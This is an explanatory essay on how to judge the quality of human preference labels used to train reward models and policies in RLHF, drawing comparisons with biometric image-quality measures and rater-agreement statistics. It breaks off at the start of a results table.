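# Judging human feedback labels by their effect on reward models and policies

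## How human feedback becomes a reward model and a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, especially large language models, on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for a good answer but most people can recognise one, such as a tactful reply or a clear summary. Most of the feedback consists of preference labels and demonstrations. A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a person judged better. A demonstration is an example of a good answer or action, which a model learns to imitate.

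Developers buy such labels in bulk, and some labels are better than others. A developer wants a label for its effect on the trained model, so one could define the label's quality by comparing a model trained with it to one trained without it. Whether that definition can work for a single label depends on how a label affects a model.

### The basic recipe

OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired about 40 contractors and first trained the language model GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts. The team split each ranking into pairs (six for four answers, 36 for nine) and used them to train a reward model, which gives an answer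 a numerical score. Finally, the team trained the policy, the model that produces the answers, to earn high scores on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

Training on demonstrations works much like ordinary language-model training. The developer adjusts the model to raise the probability of each successive word of the written answer, but leaves the prompt out of the calculation so that the model learns to answer questions rather than write them. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) treats this stage as the foundation for all later stages, and adds that they can repair some of the noise in it.

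When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on demonstrations, the loss on held-out demonstrations stopped improving after one pass through the data. They made 16 passes anyway, because the extra ones kept raising both the reward model's scores and the raters' opinion of the answers. This complicates defining quality by effect, since two reasonable measures of the same training run disagreed and someone had to choose between them.

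### From a label to a loss

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, r. To connect such numbers with human verdicts, developers borrow the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a judge picks answer A over answer B:

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

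Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), a curve that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Only the gap between the scores matters. Adding ten points to every answer changes nothing. Training then looks for the parameters that make the observed verdicts most probable, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.85 and B at 1.00. The gap is 0.85 and σ(0.85) is 0.70, so the model predicts a 70% chance that a rater will pick A. If the rater picks A, the loss is −log 0.70, about 0.36. If the rater picks B, the sign of the gap is reversed and the loss is −log 0.30, about 1.2. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) makes this reversal explicit by writing the label as z, which is either 0 or 1 and only determines which score comes first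 in the subtraction.

The slope of the loss determines how each label changes the reward model. When the predicted chance of A is 70%, a label for A widens the reward gap with a strength of 1 − 0.70 = 0.30, while a label for B narrows it with a strength of 0.70. Flipping a label from A to B therefore reverses the push and makes it stronger. The imbalance grows with the model's confidence. At a gap of 3, where the predicted chance of A is 95%, the two strengths are 0.05 and 0.95.

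If the model already ranks a pair correctly, a rater's careless mistake on that pair can therefore change the model far more than a careful label would. A careful label on a pair that the model ranks wrongly also has a large effect, and it may be the most useful label a developer can buy. The loss is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell a rater's mistake from the model's.

Minority labels are not always mistakes. Suppose raters split 70 to 30 in favor of A on this pair. The 70 labels for A each push the gap up with strength 0.30, and the 30 labels for B each push it down with strength 0.70. Both totals are 21, so the gap stays at 0.85, where the model correctly predicts a 70% preference for A. Deleting the 30 labels for B as noise would make the gap keep growing until the model predicted that nearly all raters prefer A.

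### Measuring the result

A developer can't tell a harmful label from an instructive one using the pair alone, so developers usually measure a training label's effect against a reference set of held-out labels (papers often call it a validation set). What counts as harm depends on which labels are in that set. To find labels that favoured long answers, Min and colleagues built a reference set of 2,629 pairs in which the chosen answer was both helpful and short. To find labels that rewarded flattery, they built another set of 171 pairs in which the chosen answer was helpful and objective. The same training label could easily look harmful against one of these sets and harmless against the other.

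Reward accuracy, the simplest summary of a reward model's performance, is the share of held-out answer pairs that the model ranks as the label does. Random guessing would score 50%. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Reward accuracy was 69.6% for the raters left out, against 72.4% for those whose labels were used in training. Raters from the training team agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A reward model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which raters agree. If people divide 70 to 30 on a pair, two random raters agree only 58% of the time, while a model that picks the majority's answer matches 70% of the labels.

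Reward accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between two rewards, so a pair ranked correctly by a gap of 0.01 counts as much as one ranked correctly by a gap of 5. And it depends heavily on which pairs are tested. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward models score about 20 points lower on its benchmark than on its widely used predecessor, RewardBench. One of the reward models trained in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) scores 97.8 on RewardBench and 79.8 on a collection of human preference pairs. A label's effect on reward accuracy is therefore defined only for a specific set of test pairs.

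### Two routes from labels to a policy

In the original method, the policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Without a constraint, this process tends to find answers that the reward model scores too highly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score, equal to a constant, β, times a statistical distance between the outputs of the current policy and the starting policy. In this method, preference labels affect the policy only through the reward model, and whether a more accurate reward model produces a better policy is a separate question.

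The other route does without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the penalised objective has a known best solution. In that solution, the policy's probability for an answer equals the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Turn the equation round and the reward becomes

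r = β × log(policy's probability / starting model's probability)

plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels when one subtracts the scores of two answers to the same prompt. What remains goes into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of the reward model's scores, and the developer trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs. This is direct preference optimisation, or DPO.

With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.85 means training has raised the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one about 4,900-fold. Small changes in the probability of each word can add up to a change this large, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, often hundreds of them.

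The arithmetic of the flipped label carries over to DPO. Rafailov and colleagues show that the DPO update gives a pair more weight the more strongly the policy's implied rewards disagree with its label. They consider this weighting important because they found that the model could degenerate without it. But it also gives extra weight to a mislabelled pair that the policy ranks correctly, and DPO has no reward model between the labels and the policy to average the error out.

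Lambert interprets the comparisons as showing that reinforcement learning performs slightly better than DPO, and he thinks DPO remains widely used because it is much simpler. By 2026, either method is only one part of a longer training process. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, developers increasingly train on the result of that check, so preference labels matter most where no program can check the output.

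### Why the quality of labels matters in practice

The first reason is money. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract for preference data as costing around $500,000 and running for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The buyer expects to throw out more of the early batches than of the late ones, and across the industry millions of dollars' worth of labels probably never reach a final model. Buyers would like to pay only for good work, but they need a way to identify it. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) points to two obstacles. Raters disagree with each other, so there is no answer key, and it is unclear how annotation quality affects the resulting model's performance. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) cites studies in which noisy or flipped labels made the trained model markedly worse. That damage comes from corrupting many labels at once, so a buyer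 still can't use it to price one rater's extra minute of care.

Liu and colleagues measured how more careful vetting of preference pairs affects the reward model. Their starting model averaged 71.0 across a set of benchmarks. Adding pairs vetted by people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average to 71.4. The average was 72.1 when the raters also had notes on what a good answer to that prompt should contain, and 74.2 when they followed a full protocol with search engines and other tools. Each procedure used a different subset of pairs, and the choice of subset alone could shift the result by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from the first procedure may therefore be chance, but the gain from the full protocol is hard to explain that way.

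Developers also want to know which labels to remove. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million after filtering. In an experiment on an early version of the collection, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve the reward model beyond its starting point, while adding filtered data improved it steadily. They then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in pairs that the filter had discarded because people or language models favoured the other answer. Adding these swapped pairs back improved the reward model again, since a label known to be reliably wrong is as informative as a correct one.

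The remaining decision is what to label next. Liu and colleagues chose new pairs based on the reward model's errors. For every human-checked pair that the model ranked wrongly, they pulled eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For each pair it ranked correctly, they pulled fewer the more confident it was, such as three at 70% confidence. Language models then labelled the new pairs, using similar human-labelled examples as a guide. Under this strategy, a label's value depends on what the current reward model still gets wrong, so it changes after every round of training. Lambert similarly notes that labels work best on answers from the model in training or a close relative, and that data a team cannot use promptly often becomes outdated.

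Public evidence on this process is incomplete. According to Lambert, no open model has come with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it, and the mix of human and AI-written labels behind the latest models is unknown. Many popular open datasets consist of pairs judged by a language model, so experiments on them give only indirect evidence about human labels.

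### Three views of quality

On one view, a label is good to the extent that it improves the trained model's performance, much as biometrics grades a fingerprint image by how well a matching system is expected to perform with it. On a rival view, a label is good when it correctly reports what the rater, or the population the rater represents, prefers, regardless of its effect on a model. On a third view, a label has no score apart from the model and the data around it. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states this view most clearly and reports that a pair that helps one model may harm another.

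## Quality as predicted effect: the definition used in biometrics

The idea that quality means effect on performance has been used longest in biometrics, the automatic recognition of people by their fingerprints, faces or irises. A biometric system relies on a matcher, a program that compares two samples, such as two fingerprint images, and outputs a similarity score. If the score clears a threshold, the system treats the samples as coming from one person. A false non-match occurs when the matcher rejects two samples from the same person, and a false match occurs when it accepts samples from two different people. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

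A small share of bad images can cause much of the error. *Biometric Quality* (Tabassi and Grother, 2008) reports that removing the worst 1.65% of prints from an operational fingerprint dataset cut one commercial matcher's equal error rate from 0.47% to 0.24%. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally frequent. An official who could spot a bad print while the traveller was still at the desk could take another. This requires a score computed from a single image, before any matching.

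### Character, fidelity and utility

The international standard for such scores is ISO/IEC 29794-1, whose third edition is *Information technology — Biometric sample quality* (2024). The final draft distinguishes three meanings of a sample's quality. Character covers features of the finger or face itself that nobody can control during capture, such as scars or a drooping eyelid. Fidelity is how closely the sample represents its source, so heavy compression lowers it. Utility is the "degree to which a biometric sample supports biometric recognition performance".

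A worn fingertip has low character, and scanning it again will rarely help. Cleaning the scanner will help if dirt on it has lowered fidelity. Either problem can reduce utility, which a quality score should express under the standard.

The argument for utility is that images that look good can match badly. Tabassi and Grother describe a fingerprint with clear ridges and strong contrast but few minutiae, the points where ridges end or split. A person would call it a good print, but a matcher that compares minutiae will perform poorly on it. A face-recognition program may also perform better on a slightly blurred photograph than on a sharp one. Human judgement predicts a matcher's performance only to the extent that human vision works like the matcher, and there is little reason to expect the two to be closely alike.

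### A quality score as a testable claim

Patrick Grother and Elham Tabassi developed this view of quality at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. *Performance of Biometric Quality Measures* (Grother and Tabassi, 2007) treats a quality algorithm as a black box that takes in an image and puts out a number. Whoever publishes the algorithm is claiming that low numbers go with poor matching. Anyone with a matcher and a large set of images can check that claim, without knowing how the algorithm works or what its designers thought a good image was. Grother and Tabassi said they wrote the paper because such claims need to be tested.

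A practical advantage of this definition is that matching trials can run automatically on millions of images. Grading images by hand is slow, and Tabassi and Grother point out that human examiners disagree with each other.

Samples with higher quality scores should match better than samples with lower ones, but the scores aren't expected to predict exact similarity, because similarity depends on two images and the quality algorithm processes one at a time. When a person first enrols in a system, the second image doesn't exist yet. If two separately computed quality scores could predict similarity perfectly, they would amount to a copy of the matcher.

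NIST had put the definition into practice in August 2004 with NIST Fingerprint Image Quality, or NFIQ, a free program that sorts prints into five levels, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). It measures eleven features of an image, including the number of minutiae and the share of clear ridge area, and passes them to a small neural network. The network learned its five levels from matching results. For each training print, NIST computed

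z = (s − m) / σ

where s is the print's similarity to another print of the same finger, and m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its similarity to other people's prints. A print that scores 80 against its partner and averages 10 against strangers, with a standard deviation of 7, has a z of 10 and stands out clearly. NIST then divided the range of z into levels.

Many of NFIQ's inputs measure fidelity, and its designers used matching results to determine how much each input should count. One could build a label score the same way, with rater agreement or time spent as inputs and the effect on a reward model as the target.

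A later version, NFIQ 2, gives scores from 0 to 100. Henniger, Fu and Kurz report in *Utility-based performance evaluation of biometric sample quality measures* that its developers trained a classifier to separate prints whose similarity to their partner was in the top 10% from prints whose similarity fell below a strict matching threshold. The score is the estimated probability that a new print belongs to the high-similarity group.

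### The rejection curve

Grother and Tabassi's main test is a rejection curve, which biometrics now calls the error versus discard characteristic. Schlett, Rathgeb and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations on the Evaluation of Biometric Quality Assessment Algorithms*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Collect mated comparisons, meaning pairs of samples known to come from the same finger or face, and run one matcher on all of them.
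2. Fix the threshold so that a chosen share of the pairs, often 5% or less, fails to match. This share is the starting error.
3. Run the quality algorithm on every sample separately and give each pair the lower of its two scores, since one bad image is enough to spoil a comparison.
4. Discard pairs from the lowest score upward, recompute the error among the pairs that remain, and plot it against the fraction discarded.

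Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons and 50 of them fail, for a starting error of 5%. The 100 pairs with the lowest scores contain 30 of the failures. Discarding them leaves 20 failures among 900 comparisons, or 2.2%. Discarding 100 pairs at random would remove about five failures and leave 45 among 900, which is still 5%. A perfect quality algorithm would reach zero by discarding only the 50 failures. Reaching 2.2% also means losing 70 pairs that would have matched correctly, which the curve doesn't show.

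To rank several algorithms, researchers reduce each curve to a partial area under the curve, measured from zero up to some discard limit. Smaller is better. Suppose the scores in the example are coarse, so that the 100 pairs leave in two blocks of 50, with 20 failures in the first block and ten in the second. The error stays at 5% until the first block goes and then at 30/950, or 3.2%, until the second goes. Up to a discard limit of 10%, the area is

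0.05 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.032 ≈ 0.0041

Random discarding gives 0.0050. The theoretical best, a straight line from 5% down to zero, gives 0.00125. On this measure the algorithm achieves about a quarter of the possible improvement over random discarding, even though it more than halved the error by the end.

Real quality algorithms also fall short of the ideal. Tabassi and Grother tested three for fingerprints and found that rejecting 20% of the samples only about halved the false non-matches, although NFIQ achieved its improvement after rejecting just 5%. For faces, NIST runs a continuing test called *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality*. The testers set the match threshold so that a group of accurate matchers misses 1% of true pairs, then discard the images with the lowest quality scores. A perfect algorithm would bring the misses to zero after discarding 1% of the images. In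 2022, Biometric Update's *Rank One stands out in NIST test of image quality assessment* reported a remaining miss rate of 0.59% for one of the most efficient algorithms at that point. Daon's *Ranked #1 for FATE by NIST*, a vendor's account of the August 2025 results, gives 0.30% after discarding 5%, the best of 56 algorithms in that scenario. So the leading algorithm discarded five times as many images as a perfect one would need to, and more than a quarter of the misses remained.

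### What the ranking depends on

The settings used for a rejection curve can determine which algorithm comes first. Schlett and colleagues ranked five face-quality algorithms on two datasets under 200 combinations of starting error (1% to 10%) and discard limit (1% to 20%). One dataset, LFW, contains ordinary photographs from the web. The other, TinyFace, contains images that average about 30 pixels across. The algorithm SER-FIQ typically came first on TinyFace and last on LFW. Another, PCNet, usually came last on TinyFace but came first under at least one combination of settings, and reporting only that result would have made it look good.

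Rankings were steadier at higher discard limits, where the starting error also mattered less. The team confirmed this with simulated quality algorithms. They built each one by adding a set amount of noise to the true utility, so they knew the correct order. At low discard limits, even the algorithm with the least noise sometimes came last. But high limits are the least realistic. Schlett and colleagues remark that nobody would consider a system successful if it discarded 20% of the samples it captured.

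In *Approaches to Facial Image Quality*, Halfen, Rajaraman and Wayman (2021) tested 12 quality measures on 220,000 face comparisons at the US Office of Biometric Identity Management. The best measure, and the best way to combine the scores of two images, depended on whether they counted false matches, false non-matches or both. Users disagree on which to count. The paper cites a US rule on electronic prescriptions for controlled drugs that allows at most one false match in 1,000 but sets no limit on false rejections.

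Halfen and colleagues also object to scoring images one at a time, writing that "Quality comes in pairs". For a property such as head tilt, the useful measure may be the difference between the two photographs. Tabassi and Grother had found that for NFIQ, an overall grade of fingerprint quality, the difference between two scores predicted nothing and the minimum did about as well as the average. The two findings are compatible because two equally poor prints still match poorly, whereas two faces tilted at the same angle may match well.

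Their last objection is that their office compares images that other agencies supply and generally cannot discard any. The office plans to use quality scores as weights when it combines several comparisons. A developer could similarly give doubtful preference labels less weight in training instead of deleting them.

### From fingerprints to labels

The three senses of quality have fairly natural counterparts in human feedback. Character corresponds to how clearly people prefer one answer. If the population splits evenly on a pair, the pair resembles a worn fingertip, and even a careful rater can't produce a clean label. Fidelity is whether the label matches what the rater or the population prefers. Utility is what the label contributes to the trained model's performance. The parts of the rejection curve are harder to map onto human feedback.

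| | Biometrics | Preference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | A fingerprint or face image | One person's verdict on a pair of answers |
| Matcher | A finished program, the same throughout the test | A reward model, trained on the labels themselves |
| Error | Two samples from one person fail to match | The reward model ranks a held-out pair differently from its label |
| Ground truth | Whether the samples come from one person | Other people's verdicts |
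| Discarding | Removes a comparison from the test | Removes training data and so changes the model |

The last row causes the most trouble. In the worked example, the matcher gave the same verdict on each of the 900 remaining comparisons before and after the discarding. The error rate fell because the discarded failures were no longer counted. A researcher can run the matcher once, sort the results by quality score and draw the whole curve. By contrast, discarding 100 training labels produces a different reward model, which may rank any of the held-out pairs differently, and all of those pairs are still in the test. Each point on the curve therefore requires another training run.

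The two guide lines don't carry over to reward models either. Random discarding leaves a biometric error rate about where it was, but training on fewer labels can by itself make a reward model worse. Comparing the result with the starting error would count that harm against the label score, so the score should be judged by whether it beats random removal of the same number of labels. Nobody knows the best error rate that removing 5% of the labels could achieve, so there is no theoretical best to compare against.

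One could copy the biometric procedure exactly by freezing the reward model and discarding held-out pairs. The resulting rejection curve would be valid, but it would measure how well a score identifies pairs on which the model and the label disagree, rather than how labels affect training. The model might learn the most from some of those pairs, so a score that does well on this test could be a poor guide to which training labels to buy or keep.

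Enrollment in biometrics is closer to training, because an enrolled print stays in the database and affects every later comparison with that person. A bad print therefore does lasting damage, but mainly to that one person's comparisons. A preference label has a wider effect because it changes parameters that the reward model uses to score every answer.

Assigning blame to a single item is hard even with fingerprints. Henniger and colleagues observe that the standard defines utility without settling how to calculate it for a particular sample. If a print has been through only one mated comparison and the similarity is low, either print could be at fault. They recommend comparing each sample with as many others as possible, or with a reference image known to be good, and then taking

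u = (average similarity to mates − average similarity to strangers) / √(σ_m² + σ_n²)

where σ_m and σ_n are the standard deviations of all the mated and all the non-mated similarities in the dataset. A preference label offers no such isolated comparison. It acts on the reward model together with thousands of other labels, and how much it matters can depend on which others are there.

### A fact in one case, an opinion in the other

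Whether two fingerprints come from the same finger is a matter of fact. The records may contain mistakes, but the correct answer is the same for every matcher, so an error rate of zero on the rejection curve is clearly good.

A quality score for labels may look perfect on a rejection curve and still do harm when used to filter training data. Suppose 1,000 held-out labels come from pairs on which people split 70 to 30, and the reward model ranks every pair as the majority does. The 300 minority labels count as errors, so a score that removed exactly those labels would cut the error from 30% to zero and produce a perfect-looking rejection curve. Removing every dissenting vote from the training data, however, would teach the reward model a false consensus.

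When the ground truth is a human judgment, a rejection curve measures agreement with that judgment. In *A Quantitative Method for Shoulder Presentation Evaluation in Biometric Identity Documents*, Ridao (2025) checked whether people's shoulders were square to the camera in 121 portraits. Instead of using a matcher, Ridao graded each portrait by eye, counted disagreements with those grades as errors, and plotted how the error changed as the lowest-scored images were removed. Because the grades came from one person, a second rater could have produced a different curve. Somebody could have measured the physical shoulder angle, but when two people disagree about which of two condolence messages is kinder, a researcher can only collect more opinions.

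Biometric operators usually discard a fingerprint image so they can take a better one of the same finger, but a developer who discards a label and asks a new rater gets a different person's preference. If the developer keeps asking until the answer suits the reference set, the labels will score well but reflect what people want less and less accurately.

A label's quality can still be defined by its effect, but a measured effect is only as good as the reference set used to measure it. The developer has to justify the choice of reference set on other grounds, which is easy in fingerprint matching.

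### Whether scores carry from one matcher to another

A quality score is far more useful if it holds for matchers other than the one used to develop it, but *Quality Measures in Biometric Systems* (Alonso-Fernandez, Fierrez and Ortega-Garcia, 2021) explains why it may not. If one face matcher copes well with changes in lighting and another badly, a measure of lighting predicts failures only for the second.

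NIST's researchers accepted early on that a quality score can depend on the matcher. A slide in *Performance of Biometric Sample Quality Measures* (Grother and Tabassi, 2006) reads "Matcher dependence is OK". They still designed NFIQ to work across matchers, and when Tabassi and Grother later tested it on five, it helped with all of them, by varying amounts. They argue that a general score can only rank samples, with worse samples giving worse results on each matcher, because some matchers are better than others.

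The way NIST built its training set probably helped. NIST assigned each print a separate quality level for each matcher and kept only the prints whose level was the same for all of them. Training the network on these prints is a sensible way to learn what the matchers have in common, but it gives little information about how often they differ in practice.

Later results for faces were less encouraging. *NIST FRVT Quality Assessment* (Grother, Hom and colleagues, 2021) used about 3.2 million comparisons between airport webcam pictures and visa-style photographs. Some developers' quality algorithms could predict the failures of their own matchers, but the report judged current algorithms "not effective" at predicting the failures of other developers' matchers. They were better at predicting the pooled failures of 33 matchers, and best at finding the least recognisable images. Every matcher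 fails on a face almost entirely in shadow, but smaller problems, such as a slightly turned head, affect only some of them.

Something similar may hold for labels. A rater who clicks at random probably harms most reward models, and a score checked against several models might well detect that harm. Labels are harder to score when their effect depends on what the model has already learned, as when one model ranks a pair wrongly and another ranks it correctly with high confidence. A consensus score would tend to average out those differences, although they may be what a particular developer most needs to know. Face matchers share a task and a set of right answers, while two reward models may differ in both. Zhang and colleagues' finding that a pair can help one model and harm another also suggests that scores for labels will transfer less well between models than scores for face images.

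Grother and colleagues add that when a second image of the person is available, "a match result is the ultimate quality indicator". Quality scores are for when nobody can run the match. For a label, the equivalent of a match result is its leave-one-out effect, the change in performance when a developer removes the label and retrains. Retraining for every label takes too much compute, so developers want a score that predicts the effect. They can test such a score by retraining to measure the actual effect for a sample of labels.

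Biometric data formats partly address the problem that a quality score is hard to interpret outside the system that produced it. Tabassi and Grother describe a five-byte field for each image, in which one byte holds the quality score and the other four identify the vendor and algorithm that produced it. A score for a preference label would need a longer field that identifies the reward model, the reference set and the other labels in the training set, since a change in any of them could change the score.

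## Quality as faithfulness: rater agreement and what it predicts

A score for how faithfully a label reflects someone's preference would not need such a field. If a rater prefers the shorter of two answers, a label for the shorter answer stays correct when the developer switches reward models or adds data. The developer can also check the label before training anything.

Even a developer who grades labels by their effect needs reference labels to measure that effect, and has to trust them on the grounds that they reflect what people want. Choosing the reference labels by their own effect would require a second reference set, which would require a third, and so on. If a faithful label makes a reward model worse, the problem may be with the model, which could be too small to learn the distinction the rater was making.

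A rater's preferences can differ from those of the wider population. A cardiologist who likes answers full of drug names may report that preference perfectly and still misrepresent what patients want. Nobody can observe a preference directly, so developers have to compare a label with something else, such as other people's labels for the same pair or the same rater's label on another day.

### Agreement between raters

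The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of pairs on which two raters choose the same answer. Two people tossing coins would reach 50%, so researchers usually correct for chance. Cohen's kappa does this for two raters:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. With 50% agreement expected by chance, kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.46, a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

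If the two answers appear in random order and raters must pick one, chance agreement is close to 50% and kappa adds no information to the raw agreement percentage. Kappa's correction for chance matters when one verdict dominates. Two raters who each mark a random 90% of answers as safe will agree on 82% of them by chance.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, even one that varies from item to item. It equals 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. For two options, *RedactionBench* (2026) gives these formulas:

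D_o = (1/n) × the sum over items of 2ab/(m − 1)

D_e = 2AB / (n(n − 1))

Here a and b are the votes for each option on one item, m is the number of raters on that item, A and B are the total votes for each option, and n is the total number of votes. Suppose three raters label ten pairs. They all agree on six and split two to one on four, and the 30 votes divide evenly between the first and second answers. Each split pair adds 2 × 2 × 1 / 2 = 2, so D_o is 8/30, or 0.27. D_e is 2 × 15 × 15 / (30 × 29), or 0.52, and alpha is 0.48. Two of these raters agree 73% of the time on average, so alpha is close to the kappa above.

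Researchers often judge agreement scores against fixed thresholds. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) accepts an alpha of 0.80 or more as evidence of reliability, and *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) treats data below 0.67 as too unreliable to support conclusions. Two well-known preference datasets score far below both thresholds. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref, which has four raters on each of about 10,000 pairs, and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, which has three to five raters on each of 12,000 pairs. The weighting penalises small differences on the rating scale less than large ones.

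Developers train on both datasets anyway, and they may be right to. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces the 0.8 rule to a 1980 remark by Klaus Krippendorff about researchers who look for correlations between variables they have coded by hand. Training a model is a different use of the data, so the same threshold may not suit it.

### Checking one rater at a time

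Known-answer questions, also called golden questions, are pairs with a settled answer that a buyer mixes into the ordinary work. They work only if careful raters nearly all agree on the answer. If 95% of careful raters would choose A, then over 20 such questions a careful rater gets about 19 right and someone clicking at random gets about 10. If only 60% would choose A, the expected scores are 12 and 10, and the buyer can't tell the two raters apart. Good golden questions are therefore easy, and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* proposes choosing them with the help of a reward model. They are useful for testing whether a rater is paying attention, but a rater can pass every one and still report close calls badly.

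Another way to detect careless raters is to ask the same rater the same question twice. *How Humans Help LLMs* finds that this works better than checking raters against an expert over a wide range of sample sizes, especially when people divide almost evenly on the pairs. A careful rater may have good reason to disagree with an expert, but has less reason to contradict their own earlier choice.

People often change their preferences when they judge the same answers again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one of which drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the comparisons again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6%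 (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better.

With so few comparisons, the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. But *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger audit of HelpSteer3, where the strength of some raters' preferences helped predict whether another rater would agree. Because of the gap, the retest study tested its reward models only on strong preferences.

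The 68% figure suggests that much of the apparent difference in preferences between people could be labeling error. Suppose everyone has a settled preference on each pair and reports it correctly with the same probability p. Repeating the choice 68% of the time then requires p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68, so p is 0.80 and one label in five is wrong. Two people with identical preferences would also agree only 68% of the time, slightly less often than InstructGPT's raters did on a different task.

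Neither golden questions nor repetition suits feedback from ordinary users, because a platform can't choose what they ask or make them answer twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, instead show users answers from two models, one of them stronger, and model the probability that a user picks the stronger one as

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

where μ is how often people in general prefer the stronger model and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1. If μ is 0.7, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time and a random clicker 50%. In their experiments, keeping only the labels of users with high estimated attentiveness improved the trained models. But someone who reads closely and honestly prefers the weaker model's style will also get a low η, so the filter removes unusual tastes along with carelessness.

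Consistency has the opposite weakness, because a rater can apply the wrong criterion consistently. For example, a rater might always pick the longer answer, or might take "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "easy to act on". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) says no consistency check can detect this second problem.

### The price of unanimity

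A common way to get reliable labels is to have three people judge each pair and keep only the pairs on which they all agree. Suppose each rater is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent. All three are right on 42% of the pairs (0.75³) and all three are wrong on 1.6% (0.25³), so they agree on 44% of the pairs and are right on 96% of those.

The buyer pays for 3,000 labels on 1,000 pairs and keeps about 438 pairs, 16 of them labeled wrong. A majority vote would have kept all 1,000 pairs and labeled 84% of them correctly. The discarded pairs are still useful, because when the raters split two to one, the majority is right 75% of the time, the same as a single label. For the same money, the buyer could also have bought one label for each of 3,000 pairs, and 2,250 of those labels would have been correct.

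The 96% figure holds only if the raters' errors are independent. Suppose that on a quarter of the pairs the longer answer is worse but looks more thorough. Each rater gets only 30% of those pairs right and 90% of the others, so each is still right 75% of the time overall. All three now agree on 64% of the pairs but are right on only 86% of those, and 99% of the unanimous errors are choices of the longer, worse answer. Yet agreement between two raters rises from 62.5% to 76%, and kappa from 0.25 to 0.52, so a buyer who looked only at these statistics would think the labels had improved.

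In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence of how such a shared error could arise. They blurred the text of 1,000 preference pairs and had 300 people uncover it with the mouse as they read. Raters disproportionately skipped the later parts of answers, so three raters can easily all miss a mistake in the last paragraph of a long answer. The study also suggests that time spent is a poor measure of care. Re-reading was associated with higher agreement, but long reading times were associated with lower agreement, probably because raters take longer over close pairs.

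Raters can also lose their independence because of the rating procedure. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three annotators ranked each set of reports separately and agreed 63% of the time, then discussed their rankings and agreed about 85% of the time. The discussion may well have caught real oversights, but the 85% figure doesn't measure agreement between independent judgments.

A high rate of unanimity doesn't show that the labels are right, either. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had three doctoral students in computer science label every pair, and threw out the 15% on which their preferences conflicted. If the students erred independently, so few conflicts would mean that each was right well over 90% of the time. But if they shared the same habits, they could have agreed this often while being wrong more often.

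### Whether agreement predicts the effect of training

The most direct test comes from Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes training chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger to be engaging. In one experiment, three people labeled each pair of answers in a sample of user traffic. The researchers then built three training sets: only the pairs with unanimous labels, every label including the conflicting ones, and every pair with one of its three labels picked at random. They trained two kinds of reward model on each set. A pointwise model scores one answer at a time, and a pairwise model reads both answers together and picks one. The table gives reward accuracy in percent on two test sets, one with randomly picked single labels and one with unanimous labels.

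| Training labels | Pointwise, random test labels | Pointwise, unanimous test labels | Pairwise, random test labels | Pairwise, unanimous test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 59.01 | 66.84 | 59.10 | 67.08 |
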